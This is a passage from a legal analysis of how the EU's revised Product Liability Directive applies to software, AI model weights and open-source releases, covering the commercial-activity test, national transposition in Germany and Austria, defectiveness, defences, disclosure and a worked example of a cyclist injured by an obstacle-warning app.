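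In 1988 the European Commission told a member of the European Parliament that the directive covered software, but the Commission's opinion doesn't bind courts. A 2021 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, *VI v KRONE-Verlag*, gave software companies an argument that software was not covered. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to treat rheumatic pain by leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction. The Court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the bad advice was unrelated to the paper as a physical object. A developer could argue that a program, too, is only information. The comparison is weak, because a program can act without anyone deciding to follow it, as a reader must with advice. But the case was not about software, so it remained unclear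 whether the directive covered it.

The European Parliament and Council acknowledged in recital 3 of the new directive that the meaning of "product" had caused legal uncertainty. Article 4(1) now explicitly includes software. Recital 13 lists operating systems, firmware, computer programs, applications and AI systems as examples, and it makes no difference whether the software is stored on a device or runs on a company's servers. Anyone who develops software counts as its manufacturer, including the provider of an AI system.

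### How the exemption took shape

The Commission proposed the new directive in September 2022, together with the AI Liability Directive. The draft product liability directive treated software as a product but addressed open source only in a recital, so volunteers would have had to rely on non-binding text.

Open-source organisations objected during 2023, mostly in the parallel talks on the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products whose draft used the same commercial test. The critics, including the Eclipse Foundation, a non-profit that hosts projects many companies build products on, mainly complained that the test didn't match how people make open-source software. Companies pay many of the contributors, foundations collect membership fees, and maintainers sell support. If any of these made a project commercial, the exemption would protect hobbyists but leave out most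 of the open-source software that industry uses.

The critics were right about how much open-source work companies fund, but a blanket exemption would also have had a serious flaw, because a manufacturer could have escaped strict liability for a program simply by publishing its source code. Being able to read that code would not have helped a person injured by the program.

As a compromise, legislators moved the exemption into Article 2 and added to the recitals assurances for contributors, repositories and non-profits, but they kept the commercial test without defining it. Parliament approved the text on 12 March 2024 and the Council on 10 October 2024.

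The Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), a campaign group, welcomed the result on the day of Parliament's vote. It had asked for clear exemptions and for liability to fall on those who profit substantially from free software. FSFE's *CRA & PLD* says that legislators largely met these demands and that individual developers and non-profit development will be exempt from both laws. This overstates the exemption under the Product Liability Directive, which covers individuals who charge for an app and foundations that supply software commercially. The FSFE also warned that the two laws use different wording and said it would monitor how authorities implement them.

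### The date and place of the release

The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Placing a product on the market means first supplying it in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. The directive also covers products that a business puts into service, which means using them when they have not previously been placed on the market.

On a literal reading, neither the new directive nor the 1985 directive covers a model released on 9 December. Article 2(1) applies the new directive to products released "after" that date, while Article 21 keeps the 1985 directive in force for products released "before" it. The German federal government's bill to implement the new directive, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), closes this gap by applying the old law up to and including 8 December and the new law from 9 December.

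Many models used in 2027 will have been released earlier. According to the bill's explanatory notes, updates bring older software under the new law only if they amount to a substantial modification, a change large enough to create a new product. So a model released in November 2026 would stay under the old law after a bug fix, but might not after heavy retraining.

How to count copies is less clear. EU product rules normally apply to each individual item, so a washing machine built in 2025 but first supplied in 2027 counts as a 2027 product. A model file is downloaded rather than supplied as individual items. The German notes seem to treat the software as one product with one date, but a claimant who downloaded an old model in 2028 could argue that the company supplied that copy in 2028. A company that leaves old weights online therefore can't be sure the date protects it.

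The directive can also cover authors outside Europe, because the definition depends on where the product is supplied for use, not where its author lives. Putting a model on a public website that Europeans can reach does not clearly count as supplying the EU market. But a company that advertises to European customers, offers them support or bills them would find it hard to deny that it supplies that market.

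### Is it software, source code or information?

Recital 13 excludes information from the definition of a product. Its examples are media files, e-books and "the mere source code of software". On its face, this would put anyone who publishes only source code, even a large company, outside the directive.

The directive probably does not exclude all source code. Open-source authors routinely publish their source code, so if it were never a product, the legislators would have had little need to exempt open-source software or to explain in recital 14 when software on an open repository counts as supplied. Source code and software are also hard to separate in practice, because a computer can run a program in a language such as Python directly from the text its author wrote. It is more workable to ask whether the author supplies the text for people to read or for machines to run. By that test,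 a program printed in a textbook is information, while an installable package is software, whatever form its files take.

A digital manufacturing file is a product under the directive, although it contains no program. It holds the information that a machine, such as a 3D printer, needs to make an object. The open-source exemption doesn't mention such files, but recital 16 limits liability to files that someone develops or supplies commercially. A hobbyist's free design for a blade guard would therefore fall outside the directive.

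Model weights don't fit neatly into either "software" or "source code". They are numbers that do nothing until another program loads them and uses them to compute an output. A developer could compare them to the content of an e-book, and add that recital 13 mentions AI systems but not AI models. The developer could also point out that the AI Act's preamble treats a model as one part of a system, which needs other parts such as a user interface.

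The arguments for treating weights as software are stronger. An e-book can injure someone only if a reader acts on it, whereas the weights in Omar's mower determine whether the blade stops. Legislators covered software because it can cause damage "through its execution", which describes a running model well. The German government points out that neither the directive nor its own bill defines software, which leaves both open to new technology. Most releases also include code for running the model, so the package as a whole is software even if the weights alone are not.

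A company that persuaded a court that its weights aren't software might still be liable if they are integrated into a product. The directive defines a component as any item, "whether tangible or intangible", that is integrated into a product or connected to it. The German notes explain that a component's maker can be liable even if the component is not itself a product, and give digital services as the main example. The same reasoning could apply to weights.

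Lena would be unwise to make this argument, because Article 2(2) exempts only software. She would do better to argue that the weights are software and that the exemption covers them. If a court disagreed, she could still say that she never placed anything on the market, but Article 11 would require her to prove it.

### Is it free and open-source?

Recital 14 describes free and open-source software as software whose source code is openly shared and whose licence allows "anyone" to freely access, use, modify and redistribute it. A program under the MIT, BSD or Apache licence meets this description if its author has published the source.

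Many open-weight models do not qualify for the open-source exemption because their licences restrict who can use them or how. Meta's Llama licences, for example, require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, and Meta has withheld rights to some of the models from people and companies based in the EU. A ban on commercial or military use also disqualifies a model.

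A model under an unaltered Apache licence is harder to classify if its developer has kept the training code and data private. Users can run, copy and retrain it, which favours the exemption. But the developer hasn't openly shared anything that fully corresponds to source code, and users can study the model only to a limited extent. A court would probably accept the release as open source if it looked at users' practical freedom, but might not if it read "source code" strictly. The AI Act has its own test for open-source models, which can give a different answer for the same release.

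The choice of licence seldom decides whether the directive covers a release. The directive covers only products placed on the market or put into service, and by definition both require a commercial activity. A student who posts weights free of charge under a research-only licence therefore stays outside the directive, although the release isn't open source. The legislators acknowledged in recital 14 that the open-source exemption overlaps with this requirement, since non-commercial open-source software is "by definition not placed on the market".

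The licence still matters in borderline cases because recital 14's assurances about repositories and non-profits apply only to open-source software. A university that publishes weights under a research-only licence has to use the general definition of commercial activity to argue that its release is not covered.

### Was the activity commercial?

A product supplied for free can still be supplied commercially. Article 4(7) covers any commercial supply, "whether in return for payment or free of charge". Recital 26 gives two examples of free commercial supply: products supplied in a sponsoring campaign and products manufactured for a service financed by public funds.

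The second example seems to come from *Veedfald* (2001), a case under the 1985 directive. A Danish public hospital prepared a donated kidney for transplant with a fluid made in another public hospital's laboratory, and a defect in the fluid ruined the kidney. The hospital's owner argued that the fluid had no economic purpose, since patients paid nothing. The Court of Justice disagreed, because taxpayers had financed the treatment and the activity was not charity. By this reasoning, a city that commissions a navigation app for blind residents can't escape liability on the ground that the app is free. A research grant for training a model is less like the example, since publishing research results isn't a service to patients or residents.

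The Commission's *Blue Guide*, its general handbook on EU product rules, is the best available aid for borderline cases, because the directive and the guide take their definition of supply from the same model provisions. The guide describes commercial activity as activity in a business-related context. Its factors for judging this are how regularly someone supplies products, what the products are like and what the supplier intends. Occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists normally don't count as commercial. The guide doesn't bind courts, and its factors can conflict. For example, a hobbyist may release updates every week for ten years without intending to earn money.

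#### Payment in money or personal data

Recital 14 treats software as commercial if it is supplied for a price. On this wording, even a €2 charge in an app store would count, although a court might hesitate to treat a single sale by a private person as commercial. A donation does not count as a price if everyone can get the software without donating.

Software supplied in exchange for personal data is also a commercial supply, unless the supplier uses the data exclusively to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. The Digital Content Directive contains the same exception, and Schöttle's objection that it is too narrow applies here as well. For example, an app may send its developer crash reports that identify the user. The exception applies if the developer uses them only to fix security holes, but not if the developer also uses them to choose new features or train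 the next model. Collecting data that can't be linked to a person doesn't make the supply commercial.

Model authors may not realize that collecting personal data can lose them the exemption. Some hosting sites let an author require a name and an email address before anyone can download the weights. An author who adds those addresses to a marketing list has probably supplied the model in exchange for personal data, and would then lose the exemption. If the author uses the data only to keep the model from people who might misuse it, it is unclear whether the exemption still applies, because preventing misuse may not count as improving the security of the software. It would be odd for a volunteer to lose the exemption by taking a precaution against harm, and a court could avoid that result by holding that the data were not given "in exchange" for the model. An author who doesn't need the data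 can avoid this uncertainty by not collecting it.

#### Contributors, repositories and non-profits

According to recital 14, developing or contributing to open-source software does not count as supplying it. A programmer who fixes a bug in someone else's project therefore doesn't become liable for the whole project, and this seems to hold even if an employer pays for the work. Publishing software on an open repository doesn't count as supply either, unless it is done in the course of a commercial activity. The same applies, in principle, to supply by non-profit organisations.

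These last two assurances are partly circular, since both refer back to commercial activity. They are still useful starting points, because a claimant who sues a foundation needs to point to something beyond the release itself, such as a price or a paid edition.

The directive doesn't expressly say who has to prove that an activity was commercial. Article 10's list of what a claimant must prove covers the defect, the damage and the causal link, but not commercial activity. Under Article 11, a manufacturer who claims not to have placed the product on the market must prove it. An author should therefore expect to carry the burden, and records of any income from a project and of the data it collects would help.

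### What "developed or supplied" means

The exemption covers open-source software that is "developed or supplied" outside a commercial activity, and the word "or" makes its scope unclear when one person develops the software and another supplies it.

Suppose a company downloads Lena's free model and sells copies of it to mower owners. The legislators can't have meant the exemption to protect this company, since under recital 14 the directive should apply to software supplied for a price. Read literally, though, the exemption would protect it, because Lena developed the model outside any business. Under recital 15, a manufacturer that builds free software into its product can also be liable for the software's defects, while the original author is not.

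Replacing "or" with "and" would create a different problem. A foundation could lose the exemption because the company that donated a model had trained it for its own business years before. The directive would then discourage companies from donating software to the organisations best placed to maintain it.

The most sensible solution is to judge each person by their own activity. This fits the reason given in recital 14, because placing a product on the market is an act of supply, not development. Lena would be exempt, but the company that sells her model would not. The foundation would also be exempt, but the company that donated the model would have to show that its own release had no business character. The German bill repeats the ambiguous phrase in its definition of a product, but its section on components supports the same solution, because it exempts only the maker of the open-source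 component and leaves the manufacturer of the finished product liable. Member states can't settle the point themselves, because Article 3 forbids them to be stricter or more lenient than the directive. The Court of Justice will make the final decision.

### Six common releases

The directive doesn't apply yet, so no court has ruled on the exemption, and any classification is a prediction. *Die neue Produkthaftungs-Richtlinie und OSS* (Wenglorz and Witt, 2025) treats commercial activity as the central concept and proposes a scheme for testing it. The table applies recitals 14 and 26 to six typical releases, assuming the first four have an open-source licence.

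| Release | Likely answer | Confidence | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobby project that accepts donations | Exempt | High | Only donors receive the software or its updates |
| Foundation's free library | Exempt | Fairly high | The foundation sells copies or a paid edition |
| Company's free project with paid support | Covered | Moderate | An independent foundation publishes the software |
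| Dual-licensed tool, paid copies | Covered | Very high | Very little |
| Dual-licensed tool, free copies | Covered | Moderate | A separate community publishes the free edition |
| Free app that collects personal data | Covered | High | The data serve only security, compatibility or interoperability |
| Free weights that promote a paid service | Covered | Moderate | The release is research unconnected to anything the company sells |

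Lena belongs in the first row. The directive doesn't mention donations, but a donation isn't a price if the donor gets nothing in return, and receiving a few hundred euros a year towards hosting costs doesn't make her hobby a business. The answer would be doubtful if she lived on the donations and promised large donors that she would work on the features they wanted.

The foundation benefits from the non-profit presumption. Its position is weakest on corporate membership fees, which worried the critics in 2023, because a claimant could argue that members pay the foundation to produce software for their businesses. But anyone can download the library without joining, so the fees aren't a price for it, and the presumption would have little effect if ordinary funding were enough to defeat it.

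The most disputed case is a company that gives its software away and sells support for it. The company can argue that it sells only a service, and that recital 14 mentions a price for the software but not for help with it. The claimant can reply that the company gives the software away because users become customers, which is the kind of business-related context that the *Blue Guide* describes. I think the claimant has the better argument only where support is a real source of income. A firm that once published an internal script and occasionally answers paid questions about it has a fair chance of exemption.

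A dual-licensed tool offers the same code under two licences: a free one, such as the GPL, and a paid one that frees the buyer from the GPL's duty to share the source of changed versions. The paid copy is plainly commercial. The free copy helps to sell the paid one, so a court would probably treat both as part of one business.

Recital 14 nearly settles whether the data-collecting app is exempt, but even an app that uses data only for the permitted purposes isn't automatically exempt. The exception only means that the data don't count as payment. A company that offers the app to advertise its other products may still be acting commercially.

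The last row matters most for AI companies. A company that publishes a small model for free and sells access to a larger one gains users, reputation and outside improvements from the release, which closely resembles the sponsoring campaign in recital 26. The company's best arguments are that weights are not software and that recital 14 protects releases on open repositories. Neither is strong, since the assurance about repositories doesn't extend to commercial activity. The legislators' wish not to hamper research could help a company laboratory that publishes a model alongside a scientific paper and sells nothing related to it.

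### National law in December 2026

A directive binds member states, which must write its rules into their own law, in this case by 9 December 2026. States have handled this differently, as a comparison of the two German-speaking countries shows.

Germany's federal government sent its bill to parliament in February 2026, and the Bundestag held the first reading on 4 March, according to A&O Shearman's *Germany* (2026). Hausding's *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) announced the final vote for 8 October, and the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) reported that week that the Bundestag had passed the act. On 1 December, Nicolas wrote in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) that the new rules would cover apps, software and AI systems from 9 December.

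The bill's definition of a product includes the open-source exemption, and its notes repeat the substance of recitals 14 and 15 without adding a test of commercial activity. The Bundesrat, the chamber of the German states, made seven comments on the bill, none about open source. Parliament's legal affairs committee made its own recommendation before the vote, so the act may differ from the bill in places. A defendant should take the exact wording of the exemption from the Federal Law Gazette.

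Austria will miss the deadline. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported on 4 December that consultation on the Austrian draft had ended on 12 November and that the government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. Januschewsky, who works in communications and builds software with an AI coding tool, was about to let outside users test an app for the first time. He or she argued that product liability matters more than the AI Act to small firms that make their own software. This is plausible because one person can now use an AI tool to make an app that would once have needed a team, and is its manufacturer if they sell it.

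Late transposition mainly hurts people injured by standalone commercial software. Suppose a company releases a paid drone-control app on 15 December 2026, and in January a bug in the app steers a drone into a pedestrian in Vienna. The pedestrian could claim against the app's developer without proving fault under the new directive, but under Austria's old act the developer can answer that an app is not a physical thing.

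The pedestrian can't rely on the directive itself against the developer, because the Court of Justice held in *Faccini Dori* (1994) that a directive doesn't impose duties on private parties before a state has transposed it. Austrian judges must interpret their existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they may not contradict that law's wording, and the word "physical" leaves little room for interpretation. The pedestrian could still sue the developer for negligence or, if the drone itself was defective, claim against its manufacturer under the old act.

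If those claims fail, the pedestrian may be able to recover the loss from the Austrian state. Since *Francovich* (1991), a state that fails to transpose a directive has had to compensate people for the resulting losses, provided that the directive was meant to give them clearly defined rights. The Court later held that taking no measures by the deadline is in itself a sufficiently serious breach. In this second lawsuit, the pedestrian would still have to prove the defect and the injury to show that a timely law would have led to compensation.

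The delay matters much less to volunteers. The 1985 directive has no open-source exemption, but it already gave a defence to people who neither made a product for an economic purpose nor made or distributed it in the course of business. Lena could use that defence if an Austrian court treated her model as a product under the old law. In any other member state, a claimant or author needs to check whether the national act is in force and which release dates it covers, because a state that transposes late might not apply its new law to products released in the meantime.

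## Working out who pays under the directive

If the directive covers a product, an "as is" clause doesn't protect its maker against a person the product injures. Under Article 15, neither contracts nor national laws can limit or exclude this liability. A company therefore can't avoid or reduce its liability by making users tick a box, charging less for a version without a warranty, or capping damages at the purchase price. Section 18 of the German federal government's bill contains the same ban and extends it to the injured person's legal successors, such as heirs.

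The ban applies only in relation to the injured person, so companies may still divide the cost among themselves by contract. It also has no effect on an exempt release, so the validity of Lena's Apache licence still depends on the ordinary rules on contract and negligence.

A warning is a poor substitute for the disclaimer. Under recital 31, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. Instructions do count, because Article 7 makes them part of the assessment of defectiveness. Suppose a company sells cyclists an app that warns of obstacles. Telling buyers to mount the phone upright is useful because it shows them how to use the app safely. The company gains little by adding that the app may miss obstacles, because buyers paid for it to spot them.

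A label such as "for research only" also gives a company little protection if it knows its customers build the model into consumer products. Courts look at the reasonably foreseeable use of a product, which includes some kinds of misuse.

### Which harm counts

Only natural persons can claim, although an insurer that has paid for someone's treatment may take over that person's claim. They can claim for injury, property damage and the loss of private data. Injury includes harm to mental health that doctors recognise and certify. A user may have a claim if a companion chatbot's replies push them into a depression that needs treatment, but not if the replies only upset them.

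The directive treats work-related losses differently for property and data. Someone who uses a laptop for both work and private life can claim if a defective AI agent destroys it, because the directive excludes only property used exclusively for work. For data, any professional use rules out compensation. A freelance photographer whose files the agent deletes could claim for her family pictures, but not for pictures she also shows to clients. If she can restore the files from a backup at no cost, she has no loss to claim for.

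Claims for small losses will become easier because, as Januschewsky points out, the old €500 deduction for property damage disappears. This could matter for software, where one bad update reaches many people at once. If an update deletes private files from 100,000 computers and restoring them costs €50 per computer, the losses total €5 million, and consumer organisations can sue on behalf of the group. The German government also had to drop the old German act's €85 million cap on a manufacturer's total liability for personal injury.

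Under recital 24, purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves lead to liability. This excludes much of the harm people associate with AI, such as a hiring tool that rejects women, a chatbot that invents a criminal record or an assistant that gives ruinous tax advice. Victims have to rely on other laws, including data protection and equal treatment law. The directive may matter much less for a company whose model only produces text than for one whose model steers a machine or has permission to delete files.

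### When software is defective

A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that people are entitled to expect. Courts apply the expectations of the public at large, not those of the injured person. Poor quality alone doesn't make a product defective. A program that often crashes may breach a contract, but it is defective only if the crashes endanger someone.

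This test is hard to apply to AI models, because every model makes some errors. If an obstacle detector misses 2 bollards in 100, an injured cyclist can argue that the public expects a safety product to detect a steel post. The manufacturer can reply that nobody sells a perfect detector and that riders are safer with this one than without it. The directive sets no acceptable error rate. Under Article 7(3), a court can't call a product defective solely because a better one exists, but it may still use rival models as evidence of what was achievable. If a product's purpose is to prevent harm, as with a smoke alarm, courts must also consider whether it failed to do so. The cyclist therefore has a stronger case than someone who received false information about bollards from a general-purpose model.

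The Court of Justice held in *Boston Scientific* (2015), a case about pacemakers and implantable defibrillators, that if some devices in a series have a defect, a court may treat the others as defective without examining each one. Recital 30 of the directive carries this rule forward. The rule suits software well because all copies of a version are identical, so proof of a defect in one copy helps every claimant who ran that version.

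A court normally assesses a product's safety as of the day the manufacturer placed it on the market. If the manufacturer keeps control after that, the relevant date is the day control ended or, according to the German federal government, the day of the accident if control continued until then. Control includes the ability to supply updates. A company that runs a model on its own servers clearly has control. A manufacturer that designs a system to keep learning remains liable for unexpected behaviour that causes harm.

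It is less clear whether a publisher still controls weights that users have downloaded. The publisher can't change a file on someone else's disk, which suggests that control ended with the download. But it can post a corrected version, and some programs fetch the newest version each time they start. A claimant could argue that either fact means the publisher can supply updates. A manufacturer that has control and leaves a dangerous flaw unrepaired is liable for the resulting injuries, although the directive doesn't require anyone to issue updates. If the manufacturer publishes a repair and a user fails to install it, the court may reduce or reject that user's claim. A commercial publisher of weights is therefore safer if it posts corrections and tells its users about them.

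### The manufacturer's defences

Article 11 lists the defences, which the manufacturer has to prove. One covers products that never reached the market. Recital 49 describes a related case, in which someone else removes a product from the manufacturing process against the manufacturer's will. A developer could rely on this defence if a hacker stole its unreleased weights and posted them online. The German government changed a word to limit the German version of the defence to such cases. It feared that foreign manufacturers would otherwise escape liability by saying that they had sold the product only outside the EU and that an importer had brought it in. A foreign manufacturer may object that the German rule is stricter than the directive allows.

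Manufacturers have a defence if the defect probably arose after they released the product. This defence is of little use for software under their control, because Article 11(2) withdraws it when the defect comes from an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification. Manufacturers also have a defence if the defect exists because the product complied with legal requirements.

AI companies may place most hope in the defence for undiscoverable defects. It applies if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The manufacturer's own knowledge is irrelevant. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), the Court of Justice held that the most advanced knowledge counts, provided it was accessible at the time. A company could hardly rely on this defence for a failure that researchers had described in a public paper, even if none of its engineers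 had read it.

The development risk defence will probably fail for ordinary model errors. In 1995 Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected it in a case against a drinks company, after a mineral water bottle exploded and injured a child. The company couldn't have found the hairline crack in that bottle, but the industry knew that bottles could have such cracks. AI developers likewise know that vision models miss objects and that language models produce false statements, even if they can't predict which input will cause the next error. The defence is more likely to succeed for a kind of failure that nobody had observed before.

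A manufacturer that keeps control of its product must keep up with the science, because knowledge gained while it has control counts against it. Finland and Luxembourg excluded the defence entirely under the 1985 directive, and Article 18 of the new directive lets states keep such exclusions if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026.

A court may reduce compensation if the injured person was careless, but not because a third party contributed to the harm, for example by hacking into the product through a security hole.

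### Proving a case against an AI system

Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. With an AI system, the defect and the causal link can be very expensive to prove, because the evidence is in the company's test results, training records and logs. Article 9 therefore lets a court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has shown that the claim is plausible.

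According to the notes to the German bill, a claimant seeking disclosure must already have filed the lawsuit and must point to concrete facts that make the claim to some degree probable. The defendant may have to compile new documents from information it holds, and the court can order it to present technical material in an understandable form. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate. The court can restrict access to trade secrets, but at least one person from each side and that side's lawyers must be able to see them.

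The DIHK, the umbrella organisation of the German chambers of industry and commerce, objected to these rules in *Referentenentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2025). It argued that they contradict fundamental principles of German civil procedure, in which each side normally has to find its own evidence. It expected that companies would produce elaborate documentation to protect themselves against fishing expeditions, and it asked for safeguards for trade secrets. Kulaga (2026) repeated the organisation's criticism in *Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, submitted for the Bundestag's expert hearing in April 2026, under the heading of preserving procedural fairness.

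The German government answers that German competition, copyright and patent law already contain similar disclosure rules. That weakens the objection in principle, and Germany must implement Article 9 in any case. But the business groups have a good point about cost. The government assumes 1,000 disclosure requests a year, each taking 40 minutes of work, or about €26. Forty minutes might be enough to find a kettle's test certificate, but reconstructing which data a company used to train a model, and how it tested the result, could take weeks.

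The directive also lets courts presume some facts unless the defendant disproves them. A court presumes a defect if:

- the defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered;
- the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement that is meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred; or
- an obvious malfunction caused the harm during ordinary or foreseeable use, as when a glass bottle explodes.

Courts presume a product defective if it breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. If EU law requires a system to record its own operation and the manufacturer left that function out, an injured person can use the omission to establish a defect. A regulator's findings may therefore supply much of the evidence for a later lawsuit. Ignoring a voluntary industry standard doesn't trigger the presumption. Neither does breaching a requirement aimed at a different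 harm, so someone who falls off a bicycle can't rely on the app's lack of protection against electric shocks from its charger.

After presuming a defect, a court still has to find that the defect caused the injury. It may presume that too if the injury is of a kind that such a defect typically causes. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant needs to show only that a defect, a causal link or both are likely. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of such complexity. Claimants have to argue that proof is too difficult, but they don't have to prove the difficulty or explain how the AI system works.

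The word "likely" will help claimants more in some countries than in others. German judges must normally be convinced that a fact is true, so the German government treats the rule as lowering the standard of proof. Irish courts already decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities, so the change there may be small. Ruth's figures gave only a one in five chance that Lena's original model was to blame, and a claimant with similar figures would probably lose in both countries.

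### One model, three suppliers and an injured cyclist

A university lab in the Netherlands publishes the weights of a model that recognises objects in street scenes. It uses the Apache licence, charges nothing and collects no data, so we assume the open-source exemption covers the release. A company in Munich with 30 employees trains the model further on video from phones mounted on handlebars, and licenses the result for a fee. An app firm in Hamburg builds the tuned model into a €40 app that beeps when an obstacle lies ahead, and starts selling it in March 2027. One evening the app fails to beep as Nadia rides towards a bollard. She breaks her hip and loses €200,000 in medical costs and earnings.

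Nadia's simplest claim is against the app firm. As the app's manufacturer and an integrator, the firm is liable for defects in the components it chose as well as in its own code. It can't send her to the Munich company or the lab instead.

Under section 4(1) of the German government's bill, the maker of a defective component is also liable if the component made the finished product defective. Nadia can therefore claim against the Munich company too. The provision does not apply to makers of exempt open-source components, so the lab is not liable under it. She could still sue the lab for negligence, but she would have to prove that it was at fault.

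Who is liable to her under the directive depends on where the error arose:

| Source of the error | App firm | Munich company | Lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's weights miss thin posts | Liable | Liable | Exempt |
| The further training made the model worse at seeing posts | Liable | Liable | Exempt |
| The app checks too few video frames to react in time | Liable | Not liable | Exempt |

In the last case the tuned model works properly. Even if someone argued that it contributed, Article 11 gives component makers a defence when the defect comes from the design of the finished product or from its manufacturer's instructions.

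Nadia's expert can test the lab's weights without permission, and Nadia can ask the court to order disclosure of the tuned model and the app's logs. If the lab's version detects 97 of 100 bollards at dusk and the tuned version only 80, the further training probably caused the decline. The comparison also shows that a safer model was available, which supports her claim that the app was defective. A collision is a typical result of a missed warning, so the court may presume causation. If she was reading a message as she rode, the court could reduce her compensation, for example by a quarter to €150,000.

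#### Is fine-tuning a substantial modification?

Lawyers may treat the Munich company as a business that substantially modified the lab's product. Under Article 8(2), such a business counts as the manufacturer of the modified product. A special defence frees it from liability if it proves that the defect relates to a part it did not affect. The company would want to use this defence if the defect were in the lab's original weights.

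The Munich company probably can't use the defence for businesses that substantially modify a product. The directive defines a substantial modification as a change to a product already placed on the market or put into service, and the lab did neither with its model. The company is the first business to supply the model, which makes it an ordinary manufacturer with no special defence. This fits recital 15, which says that integrators are liable for exempt software. A company that fine-tunes a free research model can therefore be liable for flaws that it inherited and never noticed.

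If the original release was commercial, for example because a company published the weights to promote its paid service, that company can be liable for errors in the original weights. Whether the fine-tuner made a substantial modification depends first on product safety law. Under the EU's General Product Safety Regulation, a change to a consumer product is substantial if it affects safety, the original risk assessment did not foresee it, and it creates a new hazard or increases the risk. The directive has a similar test for products without a specific rule. Retraining a photo-sorting model to warn cyclists would almost certainly be a substantial modification, while correcting a spelling mistake in its labels would not. Compressing a model to fit on a phone is a borderline case, because it can raise the error rate without changing the model's purpose.

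The defence about unaffected parts is hard to apply to neural networks. Full retraining may change every weight slightly, leaving no part unaffected. Some methods freeze the original weights and add a small set of new ones, but the additions still influence every output. A court could more sensibly compare the behaviour of the original and fine-tuned models. If the original also fails on Nadia's video, the fine-tuner has good evidence that the error predates the fine-tuning.

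Another dispute is whether an open-source licence counts as consent to later modifications. Article 8(2) applies to modifications outside the original manufacturer's control, and control includes changes by others that the manufacturer "authorises or consents to". Such a licence expressly permits anyone to modify the work. If that permission counted as consent, the original manufacturer could remain liable for defects that strangers introduce years later, and the strangers could argue that they are not manufacturers of the modified product.

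The German wording adds to the uncertainty. Bitkom, the digital industry's association, objected in its *Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2025) that the draft used "Einverständnis" (agreement), which is not an established legal term, and asked for the directive's own words. The German government kept the term because the German equivalents of "authorise" and "consent" refer to approving legal transactions, whereas the directive deals with practical acts such as installing a component.

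Neither wording settles whether a general licence is enough. Under recital 18, a manufacturer doesn't consent to the integration of a component merely by making it technically possible or by not prohibiting it. A licence goes further than silence, but it gives copyright permission to people the manufacturer has never met and whose changes it can't check. Courts should require approval of a particular change or an ongoing partnership, because otherwise manufacturers would be treated as controlling people over whom they have no control.

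These questions matter most to small fine-tuning businesses, which often supply components to larger firms. In its January 2026 opinion, the Bundesrat noted the financial and other burdens on manufacturers, especially makers of components. But Germany can't ease those burdens by narrowing a definition that the directive sets for all member states.

People who modify a model for themselves may not count as manufacturers. Omar trained Lena's model on pictures of his own garden and didn't supply the result as part of a business, so Article 8(2) doesn't make him one. Ruth's claim against him is still for negligence.

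### Sellers outside the EU

If the app firm were in Canada, Nadia could still claim against it, but she might struggle to enforce a judgment there. The directive therefore adds defendants inside the EU:

1. The importer, which first places the foreign product on the EU market, and any authorised representative that the manufacturer has appointed in writing are both liable alongside the manufacturer.
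2. If neither exists in the EU, liability passes to a fulfilment service provider, which is a business that handles at least two of storage, packing, addressing and dispatch for goods it doesn't own.
3. If Nadia can't identify any of these or a manufacturer in the EU, she can ask a distributor to name one of them or its own supplier. The distributor becomes liable if it fails to do so within one month.

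This list suits shipped goods better than downloads. When a consumer downloads an app directly from a Canadian website, there may be no importer, and nobody stores or packs anything. The authorised representative could become more important for AI companies, because the AI Act requires some foreign developers to appoint one. A law firm or consultancy that accepts the role should check whether its insurance covers product liability. In Nadia's case, the Munich company also remains liable as the maker of a defective component, wherever the app firm is based.

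A business that allows its name on a product can become liable as the manufacturer. In *Fennia v Philips* (2022), a case about a fire caused by a coffee machine, the Court of Justice held that a company that lets others put its trademark on a product counts as a producer. The Dutch lab should therefore think carefully before letting the app firm market the app under the university's logo. The Apache licence helps because it gives users no general right to the licensor's trademarks.

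### Could a model-hosting site be liable?

A site that only stores other people's models is unlikely to be liable. Article 8(4) extends the distributor's duty to online platforms where consumers make contracts with traders, but only if the average consumer would believe that the platform itself, or a trader under its control, provides the product. Most hosting sites show the publisher's name prominently, and their users are mainly developers. If the download is free and the licence is only a notice, there may also be no contract. A site that met the conditions could still avoid liability by naming a responsible business in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month. It might be unable to name one if it lets people publish under pseudonyms.

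A claimant might argue instead that the site is itself a distributor, since it supplies copies from its servers and earns money from subscriptions. Recital 38 distinguishes distributors from mere intermediaries and refers to the EU's Digital Services Act, which gives intermediaries conditional protection. Recital 14's assurance about open repositories is less helpful to a commercial site, because it leaves open whether the publisher's activity or the site's is decisive. The better reading is that the publisher's activity is decisive, because the publisher decides to release the software and chooses the terms.

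A site takes on more risk when it does more than store files. If it compresses a popular model and releases the new version under its own brand, it may be the manufacturer of that version. If it runs models for paying customers, it supplies software as a service, which recital 13 expressly covers.

Suppose the Hamburg firm's app sends its video to a hosting site, which runs the tuned model and returns the warnings. The app can't work without this service, so the directive treats the service as a component. If the service is defective, the site's operator could be liable alongside the app firm. The operator couldn't easily defend itself by saying that another company trained the model, because the operator chose to sell the model's output.

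### Sharing the bill, and what happens in an insolvency

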